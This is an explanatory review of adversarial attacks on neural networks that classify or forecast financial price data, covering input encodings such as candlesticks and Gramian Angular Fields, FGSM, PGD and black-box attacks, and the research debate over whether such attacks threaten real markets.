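# Adversarial robustness of neural classifiers for financial charts and price series

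## Financial price data as model input, and how adversarial examples are made

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gives a different, usually wrong, answer. Researchers first studied such inputs in neural networks that classify photographs. Some have since looked for them in networks that classify price data, such as stock charts, minute-by-minute exchange rates or the orders waiting at an exchange. The change to the input is called the perturbation, and the largest change the attacker may make is called the perturbation budget. Both depend on the form of the input, because the same price movement changes a table of numbers, a drawn chart and a matrix in different ways.

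### Bars and candlesticks

A busy market produces far more trades than most models use, so price data usually consists of four prices for each fixed period, such as a minute or a day: the open (the first price), the high, the low and the close (the last price). This is called OHLC data, or OHLCV when the traded volume is included.

A candlestick shows the prices for one period. A thick "real body" runs from the open to the close, and thin lines called shadows run from the body up to the high and down to the low. In the convention that Chen and Tsai (2020) describe in *Encoding candlesticks as images for pattern classification using convolutional neural networks*, the body is white if the price rose over the period and black if it fell.

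Traders name certain arrangements of a few candlesticks and read these candlestick patterns as signals. A morning star is a downtrend followed by a long black bar, a short bar and a long white bar, and it supposedly signals a rise. The evening star is its mirror image. Chen and Tsai cite an encyclopedia that lists 103 such patterns. A network can learn to recognize these patterns whether or not they predict prices.

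### What the network receives

The simplest input is the raw price series. Ten one-minute bars make a table of ten rows and four columns, or 40 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers first so that a $10 stock and a $400 stock are comparable.

A second option is to give the model an image of the price chart. The best-known model of this type comes from Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2021), in *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2023. Dixon and Zeng (2024) rebuilt it and describe the layout in *How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?* Each day takes up three columns of pixels on a black background, with one white pixel for the open, a vertical bar from low to high, and one white pixel for the close. The image also includes a moving average line, and volume bars at the bottom. A five-day chart is 32 pixels high and 15 wide,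 and the 20-day version is 64 by 60, according to the slide deck *Introduction to "(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends"*. Scaling each window's price range to the fixed height keeps the shape of the price path but removes its level. Jiang and colleagues found this scaling to be a key source of the model's predictive power.

Price data can also be turned into images using technical indicators, which traders compute from past prices and volumes. Examples include moving averages and measures of momentum. Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, computes 15 indicators over 15 trading days of Shanghai gold prices and arranges them in a matrix, with one row per indicator and one column per day. Ma rescales each row to the full range of grey, puts correlated indicators next to each other, and enlarges the result to 256 by 256 pixels. The enlarged image's 65,536 pixels represent only the 225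 values in the matrix.

Models that work on very short horizons often take as input snapshots of the limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders. A snapshot typically gives the best few prices on each side and the quantity waiting at each. Unlike OHLC data, which summarize completed trades, it shows orders that have not yet been filled.

*When Price Charts Rhyme* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides one fairly clean comparison of input forms. The researchers forecast a stock's return by finding the past windows most similar to the present one and averaging what followed them. They ran this rule on pictures, raw price and volume numbers, and a text version of the same 20 days. The resulting portfolios had Sharpe ratios (average return relative to its volatility) of 2.81, 2.47 and 1.42, respectively. Pictures did best, but their lead over numbers was modest. The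 Sharpe ratio for pictures rose to 6.37 only after the researchers retrained the image model on stock returns.

### The Gramian Angular Field

The candlestick experiments directly attack the remaining form, the Gramian Angular Field (GAF). A GAF is a matrix that turns a time series into an image by taking cosines of sums of angles. Wang and Oates (2015) devised it in *Imaging Time-Series to Improve Classification and Imputation* so that image networks could classify any kind of time series. Their method, which combined the GAF with two related encodings, had the lowest or tied-lowest error on 9 of 20 standard datasets, including heartbeats and fish outlines. The survey *Deep Learning for Time Series Classification and Extrinsic Regression* (2023) lists several other such encodings, but the candlestick researchers used the GAF.

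Take three closing prices, 10, 12 and 11. The first step scales each price p to a value x between 0 and 1:

xᵢ = (pᵢ − min p) / (max p − min p)

This gives 0, 1 and 0.5. The next step turns each value into an angle, φᵢ = arccos xᵢ, which gives 90, 0 and 60 degrees. Finally, each cell of the matrix is the cosine of the sum of two angles:

Gᵢⱼ = cos(φᵢ + φⱼ)

| | 10 | 12 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | −1 | 0 | −0.87 |
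| **12** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **11** | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Each diagonal entry is cos 2φ, the cosine of an angle added to itself. Since cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1 and cos φ = x, the entry equals 2x² − 1. For x = 0, 1 and 0.5 this gives −1, 1 and −0.5, as in the table. Because the scaled values are never negative, the inverse formula x = √((Gᵢᵢ + 1)/2) recovers the scaled series exactly from the matrix. Wang and Oates also allow scaling to the range from −1 to 1, where the diagonal no longer distinguishes 0.5 from −0.5.

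The original price level cannot be recovered, though. The prices 100, 120 and 110 give the same matrix as 10, 12 and 11, and as 10.00, 10.02 and 10.01, so a minute of small price moves can have the same image as a minute of large ones.

The other cells add no information, because each follows from two scaled values:

Gᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ − √(1 − xᵢ²) · √(1 − xⱼ²)

So if an attacker changes only one off-diagonal cell, the resulting matrix could not have come from any price series.

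### Recognising a pattern and forecasting a price

Researchers train networks on these inputs for two quite different jobs, and the literature tends to run them together.

One job is to recognise a pattern. The correct answer is then a rule label, a class that a program can compute from the input itself. Chen and Tsai's GAF network is the standard example. They cut the data into windows of ten bars and encoded four series from each, so that the input has 10 × 10 × 4 entries. The network sorts each window into one of eight candlestick patterns or a ninth class for everything else. The labels come from a trading textbook's rules. A regression line through seven closing prices has to be steep enough to count as a trend, and the bars that follow have to have the right shapes. (For real prices Chen and Tsai loosened some of the rules, since the strict ones matched too few windows.)

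The network is small, with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by one ordinary layer. It reached 92.42% average accuracy on simulated prices and 90.7% on euro-dollar minute bars. The second figure comes from 350 test windows, so it is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. It is unclear how much the GAF contributed to this accuracy. On simulated OHLC data, the GAF network scored 88.78%, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the series step by step, scored 88.58%. The GAF network had a clear lead only after Chen and Tsai replaced the four prices with the close, the two shadows and the real body, which raised its accuracy to 92.42% and the LSTM's to 88.96%.

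Some networks are trained to imitate rules that a short program can apply without error. Chen and Tsai justify this by saying that hand-written rules are cumbersome and give no graded score. That is partly fair, though their own labels came from such rules. *Trading via Image Classification* gives a better-developed reason, based on the premise that future prices are almost unpredictable while professional traders act systematically. A model therefore has more to learn from how people trade than from what prices do next.

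The other task is forecasting, where the correct answer is an outcome label, a class that depends on what the price does after the window ends. Jiang and colleagues' chart forecaster uses a label of 1 if the return over the next 5, 20 or 60 days is positive, and 0 otherwise. Sezer and Ozbayoglu (2019), in *Financial Trading Model with Stock Bar Chart Image Time Series*, label 30-by-30-pixel charts "buy", "sell" or "hold" from the slope of later prices. Ma's label is 1 if tomorrow's close is above today's.

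Classifiers that forecast stock price moves are unlikely to reach 90% accuracy. When Dixon and Zeng sorted stocks into ten groups by the network's predicted probability of a rise over the next five days, the group averages ranged only from 0.29 to 0.64. Weak forecasts can still produce large returns on paper when applied to thousands of stocks. In Dixon and Zeng's test on 2001–2019 data, buying the top group and selling the bottom one earned 80% a year with equal weights and 23% with larger companies weighted more heavily. They acknowledge that such returns may not be achievable in practice. In the 2026 retrieval study, Chen and colleagues retrained the 20-day version from scratch and tested it through 2025. They found a return of 61% a year with equal weights, and 29% after trading costs.

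The distinction matters for attacks because a perturbation can change a pattern label but not an outcome label. If someone shortens the last bar of a morning star far enough, the window no longer shows a morning star, and the network should change its answer. An outcome label depends on tomorrow's close, which editing the chart doesn't affect. An attack that changes the prediction may even make it correct, and this will happen fairly often with a forecaster whose confidence is this low.

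### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The idea of adversarial examples came to finance from image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make deep image classifiers fail; *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) treats this as the first attack on such networks. Their method was slow because it solved an optimisation problem for every image. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of the effect and a method that needs only one step. In 2019 Fawaz and colleagues applied gradient-based attacks to networks that classify time series, and Ma reports that the standard methods worked there too. Chen, Shur and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner*, applied the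 idea to Chen and Tsai's candlestick network.

Szegedy and colleagues asked for the smallest change that produces a class t of the attacker's choosing. Writing x for the original input, x′ for the altered one and C for the classifier, the problem is:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² subject to C(x′) = t, with every pixel between 0 and 1

Goodfellow and colleagues instead fix the size of the change and look for the most damaging direction. They start from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change then raises the score, so with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the score rises by ε·m·n. The total effect grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. They argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the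 same method to work.

This suggests that drawing prices as pictures could make a model easier to attack. Ten price bars take up 40 numbers in a table, 400 in GAF matrices, and several thousand pixels or more in a chart. The comparison is rough because a network with more inputs usually puts a smaller weight on each.

The one-step method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

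J is the loss that training minimizes, and it is large when the model, with parameters θ, gives the correct class y a low probability. Training uses the gradient of J with respect to the parameters. FGSM keeps the parameters fixed and uses only the sign of each component of the gradient with respect to the input. On handwritten digits, with pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In a colour photograph that Goodfellow and colleagues show as an example, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the predicted class.

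In an invented example, a linear model takes the scaled prices 0, 1 and 0.5, with weights −2, 1 and 3 and a constant of −2.4. The score is 0 + 1 + 1.5 − 2.4 = 0.1, and a positive score means "up". With ε = 0.02, the attack raises the first value and lowers the other two, to 0.02, 0.98 and 0.48. The score drops to −0.02, which changes the prediction to "down".

Now suppose the attacker can change only the prices. The same perturbation turns 10, 12 and 11 into 10.04, 11.96 and 10.96. But the system scales prices before the model receives them, and these three scale to 0, 1 and 0.479. The score is about 0.04, which still means "up". The scaling has undone most of the attack, so it matters whether a researcher perturbs the prices or the scaled input.

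Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. PGD is usually the stronger attack, because the best direction changes from step to step. Ma takes ten steps of ε/10 each from the unaltered image. These steps can never add up to more than ε, so the projection onto the budget never changes anything, and the attack uses its whole budget on a pixel only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Many researchers take larger steps and start from several random points, so Ma's version is probably a little weak, and the damage it causes is better read as a minimum.

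The permitted region depends on how one measures size. For a perturbation δ the two common limits are:

maximum norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε

The maximum norm caps the change to each input but not the number of inputs changed. Projection clips each value to within ε of where it started. The L2 norm caps the overall length of the perturbation, and projection shrinks the whole perturbation to fit. An L2 attack also steps along the gradient itself, ε · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂, and so concentrates most of the perturbation where the model is most sensitive. In the chart forecaster, that would be at the right-hand edge. Chen and colleagues, in the 2026 study, measured how strongly each pixel affects the forecast and found the sensitivity concentrated in the last one or two trading days. FGSM under the maximum norm changes the oldest day on the chart by as much as the newest, provided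 the gradient there isn't exactly zero.

The maximum norm and the L2 norm can give very different sizes for the same change to a chart. Brightening or darkening all 3,840 pixels of a 64-by-60 image by one grey level out of 255 gives a maximum norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of at most 0.25. Moving one closing tick up by one row blackens one white pixel and whitens one black one, which gives a maximum norm of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 norm of 1.41. A maximum-norm limit of one grey level allows the first change and excludes the second, although only the second shows a different price.

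### Attacks with less knowledge

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks because the attacker needs full knowledge of the model's parameters to compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

Random local search works under those conditions, and it is the method behind the candlestick attacks. In the version that Chen and colleagues published in 2020, the program multiplies each of the ten diagonal entries of a GAF matrix by a random number between 0.99 and 1.01. It recovers the price series from the altered diagonal, encodes that series as a complete new matrix, and checks how the network classifies it. Then it perturbs again from where it stands, going back to the original after every three rounds. Because it rebuilds the whole matrix each time, the cells always fit together. An attacker keeps the windows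 that change the answer. (Chen and colleagues kept the ones that did not, to use as training data.)

Changing a diagonal entry by one per cent does not change the corresponding price by one per cent. In the small example, the third price, 11, has the entry −0.5. Multiplying this by 1.01 gives −0.505, which corresponds to a price of 10.995. The same multiplication hardly changes an entry near zero. The highest and lowest prices in the window have entries of 1 and −1, and multiplying these by 1.01 would put them outside the range of a cosine.

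Blind search of this kind works poorly on photographs. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Szegedy and colleagues found random sampling around an image inefficient because adversarial images are sparse in a space with so many dimensions. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the effects cancel on average. Blind search is far more likely to succeed when there are only ten positions to vary.

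Attacks also differ in what they aim for. In the terms of *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020), a targeted attack seeks one specific wrong class and an untargeted attack accepts any. The targeted form of FGSM lowers the loss for the chosen class t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, t))

Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for a model that answers only "up" or "down", because there is only one wrong answer. They differ considerably for a model with eight patterns and a class for everything else. For example, turning a morning star into "no pattern" is much easier than turning it into an evening star.

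An attacker without access to a model can also build a substitute and compute perturbations on it, hoping that they will transfer to the original model. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks with different designs and different training data. Goodfellow and colleagues measured it between two digit classifiers, one of which they had trained on adversarial examples to make it resistant. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network made the resistant one err 19.6% of the time, and perturbations computed on the resistant one made the ordinary network err 40.9% of the time. The rates may differ for price data, but trading firms train on much the same public price history, which should make a convincing substitute easier to build.

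The methods so far compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single change v, computed in advance, that works on many unseen inputs. The attacker looks for a v within the budget that makes C(x + v) differ from C(x) on as large a share of inputs as possible. The linear explanation makes the existence of such a v less surprising, because the most damaging direction in a linear model depends on the weights and the class under attack, not on the particular input. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with a logistic regression, a linear classifier, that told handwritten threes from sevens with 1.6% error. Adding one pattern to the digits of one class and subtracting it from those of the other raised the error to 99% at ε = 0.25.

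Universal perturbations may be the most relevant variant for live markets, because someone who wants to disturb a trading model by placing orders has to commit to them before the rest of the price window exists. Researchers who attack order-book models have used universal perturbations for this reason.

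## What researchers conclude from these attacks

Researchers who have attacked price models agree that a small, carefully chosen change to the input can often change the forecast. They disagree about why this matters. Some see a danger that traders and regulators have overlooked. Others use the attacks as a laboratory test of how badly a model can behave, and don't assume that anyone would carry them out. A third group uses perturbations to explain models or train better ones, and isn't concerned with attackers. These views are compatible, and *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) includes parts of all three.

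### A neglected danger to markets

Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) present their experiments in *Taking Over the Stock Market* as a warning to the finance community. They consider an attacker who controls the price data that a broker sends to automated traders. Changing the data by 0.02% of the share price made three forecasting models predict a rise almost every time.

Researchers worry less about the single victim than about the wider market. Trading programs act within milliseconds, so their owners notice odd behaviour only afterwards, and the small changes used in these attacks look like routine data errors. Because firms guard their code, inexperienced traders may all run the same few open-source programs. If many of these programs went wrong at once, they would distort the market's apparent supply and demand, and programs without the weakness would react to the distortion. Nehemya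 and colleagues call this a "cascade effect".

In experiments by Nehemya and colleagues, a perturbation computed for one model also fooled the other two. They think this is probably because the three models shared some of their code. The cascade is a conjecture, since the experiments did not include a market in which one program's trades could affect another's.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generalize this worry in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI. Financial firms connect models to automatic actions, such as blocking a payment or rebalancing a portfolio, and the results later become new input. A small error can therefore persist and grow. This is plausible, but feedback can also shrink an error, because when one program sells for a bad reason, other traders have a reason to buy.

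### The self-fulfilling crash

The most dramatic warning comes from Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues (2025), in *The Black Tuesday Attack*, who argue for it without running experiments. The title refers to the crash of October 1929. They claim that someone could alter a few real share prices slightly, so that forecasting models predict a fall in the whole market, and that selling on this forecast would make it come true. The attacker would not have to break into any computer, because the models read market prices anyway. The argument has four premises:

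1. Firms train their forecasting models on much the same public data, so an outsider can train a similar model.
2. Small price changes that make the outsider's model forecast a steep fall will also make the firms' models forecast one.
3. Someone with enough money can bring those price changes about in the real market.
4. Enough investors follow the forecasts, automatically or by choice, for their selling to push the market down. The fall then confirms the forecast and prompts more selling.

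The premise about shared data is reasonable, though outsiders can't check it, because firms keep their models secret, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge.

Transfer between models has the best experimental support, and there is also a theoretical reason to expect it. A network learns any correlation that helps it predict, however fragile, so two networks trained on the same data should learn many of the same fragile correlations. Nehemya and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues both found that perturbations transferred between price models. But each team built all the models it tested and trained them on the same data, and the models forecast a single stock a few seconds or minutes ahead. Nehemya and colleagues also pushed the forecasts up, not down. Neither team made a model forecast a steep fall in a whole index or tested a model that a trading firm uses. Outside finance, attacks are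 often weaker when the attacker has to guess details of the target. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

A simulation gives only partial support to the claim that someone can cause the price changes. Goldblum and colleagues added orders to recorded order books, where other traders cannot respond, and changed the quantities on offer but not the prices. The crash argument depends on real prices reaching particular values while other people are trading. Hofweber and colleagues concede that other traders might spoil the attempt, but reply that an attacker can keep trying and that the risk is real even if success is uncertain. Repeated attempts can overcome bad luck, such as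 a large order from someone else at the wrong moment, but they would all fail for the same reason if the firms' models are too different from the attacker's, or if too few investors follow them.

No experiment supports the premise about selling, and Hofweber and colleagues do not estimate how much money follows such forecasts. Automated selling can trigger more selling. Goldblum and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, to which unstable trading programs contributed. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Such investors would deepen a fall, but something else would have to start it.

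A false forecast might not start a sell-off, because not every strategy sells when forecasts worsen. The portfolios built on the chart forecaster described earlier buy the stocks with the best forecasts and sell those with the worst. If every forecast dropped by the same amount, the ranking and the portfolio would stay the same. A program that trades the index would react differently, so the outcome depends on how much money is invested in each kind of strategy.

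Hofweber and colleagues also suggest why the damage might last. People can normally recognize an adversarial example because the model's answer is wrong. Here the forecast comes true, so nobody has an obvious reason to distrust the model, and investors may conclude that the fall was justified. But investors who think shares have become too cheap have a reason to buy even if they don't know about the attack. In 2010 prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, months before regulators published an explanation. Hofweber and colleagues accept that nobody can predict how long a fall would last.

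The researchers conclude that such attacks are "very likely technically feasible". That seems too strong because one premise is untested and the evidence on two others comes from simplified experiments. But their paper gives regulators a good reason to find out how much money is invested based on similar forecasts. No one seems to have published a reply so far.

### A stress test without a realistic attacker

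Ma attacks the pixels of chart and indicator images and calls this a "representation-level stress test", meaning that it measures the worst-case sensitivity of one way of drawing the data combined with one network design. Ma does not claim that anyone would do this in a market. That caution is sensible, because a trading firm's own software draws the image, and an intruder who could change its pixels could probably do something more profitable. Ma values the test for comparisons, such as whether a model that sees two images of the same prices can rely on one when the other is corrupted.

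Goldblum and colleagues similarly say that attacks computed separately for each input pose no "real security threat", because they depend on three unrealistic assumptions. The attacker must know in advance whether the price will rise, fall or stay about the same. The attacker must also choose the orders at the start of the window using data from its end, and must have the parameters of the victim's model.

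Researchers still find the attacks useful for checking a model. Traders usually check a model by backtesting, or running it on past data, but that only shows how it behaves in conditions that have already occurred. An attack searches for conditions in which the model would behave badly.

The term "stress test" may mislead readers who know it from banking, where it checks whether a bank would survive a plausible disaster such as a deep recession. An adversarial perturbation doesn't have to be plausible. Random orders with a much larger budget than the attacks barely impaired Goldblum and colleagues' models, so a model that fails under attack may still perform well under ordinary market noise.

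However, Goldblum and colleagues also test universal perturbations, which avoid all three assumptions, and call them a feasible threat. They also point out that attackers have an unusual advantage in markets, because an order placed on an exchange appears directly in the public data that other traders' models use. A change to a road sign, by comparison, has to survive being photographed from an unknown angle.

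### Do real attackers use gradients?

Doubts about whether attackers are realistic extend well beyond finance. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), including FGSM co-creator Ian Goodfellow, examined the assumptions behind research on defences. They found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a fixed budget. They looked for a real product that someone would want to attack this way, using changes no human could notice, but found no compelling example. The attackers they considered had no need for such subtle changes. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, spammers write their messages from scratch, and people who stream boxing matches illegally crop the picture visibly because their viewers don't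 mind.

A false news report is the market equivalent of the knocked-over sign. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the stock market briefly lost $136 billion in value. The attack, which Nehemya and colleagues themselves cite, required no knowledge of anyone's model. Hofweber and colleagues could answer that people soon expose a false report, whereas a forecast that comes true arouses no suspicion. That answer depends on their claim that the damage would last.

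Another reason the usual limit on perturbation size suits real trading poorly is that nobody can compare the manipulated prices with those that would have occurred without the attacker. The attacker has to hide the trades and pay for them, and a size limit captures neither constraint well.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made these defences a priority. Presenting the work in 2023, they reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain, about 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they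 found tricks that have been known for decades.

Their explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers have mostly ignored cost. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point about gradients for systems that detect network intrusions. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is one part of a larger system.

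One reply is that missing evidence proves little, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge at the end of their slides that they cannot prove their claim "yet". This reply is stronger in finance than elsewhere because a manipulated price series looks like any other, whereas a phishing page leaves a copy that someone can examine. Trading firms also have little reason to publicise their losses, though none of this is evidence that attacks have happened.

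Another reply is that attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run a similar search by trying random changes and keeping the best, which is roughly how the candlestick attacks work. But the attacker must see how the model responds, and a trading firm doesn't publish its forecasts. Outsiders see at most some of its trades, which are anonymous and mixed in with everyone else's.

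Raff and colleagues take a middle position, rating attacks with full knowledge of the model as impractical for the average company but attacks with partial or minimal knowledge as realistic. They assume that the attacker can submit inputs and see the model's answers, so their rating doesn't apply directly to trading.

They also work out when a company should pay for a resistant model. Suppose that the ordinary model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that all of these succeed. A resistant model defeats the attacks but loses z in accuracy on every input. If all errors cost the same and the extra training is free, the resistant model is worth having only if:

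z < A · p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, a resistant model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it overall. At the same attack rate, a price forecaster that is right 53% of the time could lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy in exchange for resistance.

The rule changes if a successful attack costs far more than an ordinary error, as it would in a crash. But most of the cost of a crash would fall on people other than the firm that owns the model. Hofweber and colleagues note a similar problem for a company whose share price is attacked, since it doesn't control the models that forecast the price. So a trading firm could be right to ignore the danger for its own purposes, even if the market as a whole should not.

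### A tool for explaining and training models

These doubts about attackers don't affect researchers who use perturbations for other purposes. *Explainable Deep Convolutional Candlestick Learner* (2020), an earlier paper from the group behind the candlestick attacks, uses them to explain a network's answers. It alters a few bars and checks which changes make the network give a different answer. If a trader would also change their answer, the network has probably learned the right features. The paper concludes that its network sees candlesticks much as people do. This is a stronger claim than the method can support, because the search finds only some of the changes that matter. The network could respond sensibly to those and still depend on something that a trader would ignore.

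In their later study, Chen and colleagues train on perturbed windows that should still show the same pattern, hoping to make the network more stable and accurate. They treat a changed answer as a mistake when the altered bars still form the same pattern, whereas in their earlier study, which aimed to explain the network, they treat it as useful information about the network.

*Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (2018), by Feng and colleagues, applies adversarial training to forecasts of stock movements. On two datasets, their model outperformed every method they compared it with, including one that handles the randomness of prices by random sampling. They suggest that perturbations chosen to be harmful help the model generalise better than random sampling does, because random sampling doesn't control the size and direction of the change.

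Goldblum and colleagues also used their universal perturbations to explain the models' behavior. The perturbations created artificial peaks and troughs, which suggested that the models predicted prices would return towards their recent average.

Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exclude work aimed at better generalisation from their criticism. The value of such work depends on whether the trained model forecasts unaltered prices better and, for the candlestick work, whether the explanations are correct, even if no one ever attacks a trading model.

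### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to a handful of questions:

- What counts as a small change? Nehemya and colleagues measure it as a percentage of the share price, Ma in levels of grey, and Goldblum and colleagues mainly in dollars. A change that is tiny on one of these scales may be large on another.
- What counts as a successful attack? Some of the forecasts that end up where the attacker wants them were there already, and a candlestick network that changes its answer may be right to do so.
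- How much skill did the model have to lose? Many price forecasters do only slightly better than chance, even on unaltered data.
- Who can reach the input? Pixels, a broker's data feed and the public order book require very different kinds of access.
- Do defences work at an acceptable cost? Feng and colleagues found that adversarial training improved their forecasts, while Nehemya and colleagues found that it damaged theirs.
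- What does a changed forecast cost a trading system in use? The crash argument depends on the answer, and so does any estimate of what a single firm could lose.

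## What counts as a small change to a price series or chart

A small change to a photograph usually means one that people cannot see, but this standard is hard to apply to prices. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compare changing one point of a time series to changing a whole row or column of pixels, because the viewer sees a single curve and notices a kink in it. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a study of attacks on stock data, also treats changes to series as more noticeable than changes to images. The problem is worse with candlesticks. Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that a change too faint to see in an image can be obvious in the prices behind it, for example if it turns a white bar black.

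A large change can go unnoticed, since nobody has the original prices for comparison. "Imperceptible" therefore has no single meaning here, and researchers have measured the size of a change in several ways.

### Measures in use

| Measure | Example of a limit | What the limit ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | One grey level out of 255 | Whether any price has changed |
| Percentage of price | 0.02% of the share price | How much the price normally moves |
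| Number of entries changed | One entry in 30 | How far that entry moves |
| Smoothness | A penalty on jumps between neighbouring changes | The overall size, unless a second limit covers it |
| Shares or money | The dollar value of added orders | How much the model's input changes |

A price change given as a percentage is hard to judge without the time scale. The 0.02% that Nehemya and colleagues used is two cents on a $100 share. Two cents is 1/200 of the price range in a fifteen-day window where the price ranges over 4%, but 1/5 of the range in a ten-minute window where it ranges over 0.1%. Many models receive prices scaled to the window, so for them the size of a change relative to the range matters more than its size relative to the price.

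The number of changed entries is a more natural measure for records of separate events. Zeng and colleagues note that an attack on transaction records can succeed by altering a few of them, whereas attacks on time series usually spread small changes over many points.

Different measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders, as an experiment by Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models*, shows. They trained a small convolutional network to choose between "buy" and "sell" from 30 daily changes in Google's share price, looking two weeks ahead. One attack used FGSM and moved all 30 inputs by up to $4.54, the average daily change. The other, the single value attack, tried a change at each of the 30 positions and kept the most damaging one. It moved that input by up to $10.40, two standard deviations of the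 daily changes. At these limits, the sizes are:

| | FGSM | Single value attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs changed | 30 | 1 |
| Maximum norm | $4.54 | $10.40 |
| L2 norm | about $25 | $10.40 |
| Sum of all changes | about $136 | $10.40 |

The single value attack is more than twice as large as FGSM by the maximum norm, less than half as large by the L2 norm, and a thirteenth as large by the sum. It reduced both the model's Matthews correlation coefficient and its simulated trading profit by about half as much as FGSM did.

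These sizes are changes to daily differences, which are the network's input. Raising one difference by $10.40 raises the price on that day and every later day in the window. Misreporting a single day's price would change two differences in opposite directions, so the "single value" is not a single price. The 30 FGSM changes can also add up. If all had the same sign, the last price in the window would be off by $136.

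Gallagher and colleagues chose their limits so that the altered movements would still look normal to an observer. But the limits apply only to the change, not to the resulting movement, so the attack can turn a share's one-day rise of two standard deviations into a rise of four, which an observer might well notice.

### What one row of pixels is worth

Ma draws each price chart 256 pixels high and uses the upper 75%, or 192 rows, for prices. If the highest price in the window is 4% above the lowest and the software stretches this range over all 192 rows, each row covers about 0.02% of the price, or two cents on a $100 share. A smaller movement can shift the plotted price by at most one row. Since US shares trade in steps of one cent, roughly half of all one-cent changes in this example leave the picture unchanged.

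Ma's main experiments allow each pixel to change by at most one grey level. Moving a mark by one row, the smallest price movement the chart can show, requires a much larger change in pixel values, so these attacks cannot represent a change in price.

Some modest price changes, however, alter most of the picture. Suppose an attacker raises the highest price in the window by 0.2%. The range grows from 4% to about 4.2%, and the software must fit this larger range into the same 192 rows. The mark for another price near the top moves down about nine rows, and one in the middle moves down four or five. Although the attacker changed only one price, a pixel measure would include the movement of marks all over the chart.

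Ma's smallest budget is a quarter of a grey level, which is too small a change to store in the 8-bit format Ma uses for the images. That format has only 256 whole levels. The software converts the levels to fractions when it loads an image, and the attack changes those fractions. Saving the attacked image in the same format would round each pixel to the nearest whole level, erasing any change of less than half a level and increasing a change of three quarters to a full level. An attacker using the smallest budget would therefore have to alter the numbers in memory, after the software loads the image and before the network receives it.

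Most pixel perturbations correspond to no possible price series. The price area of the chart has 256 × 192 = 49,152 pixels. Even if each pixel could only stay the same or move by one level in one direction, there would be 2⁴⁹¹⁵² possible images. The software draws in fixed shades, so the original is the only one of these images it could have drawn.

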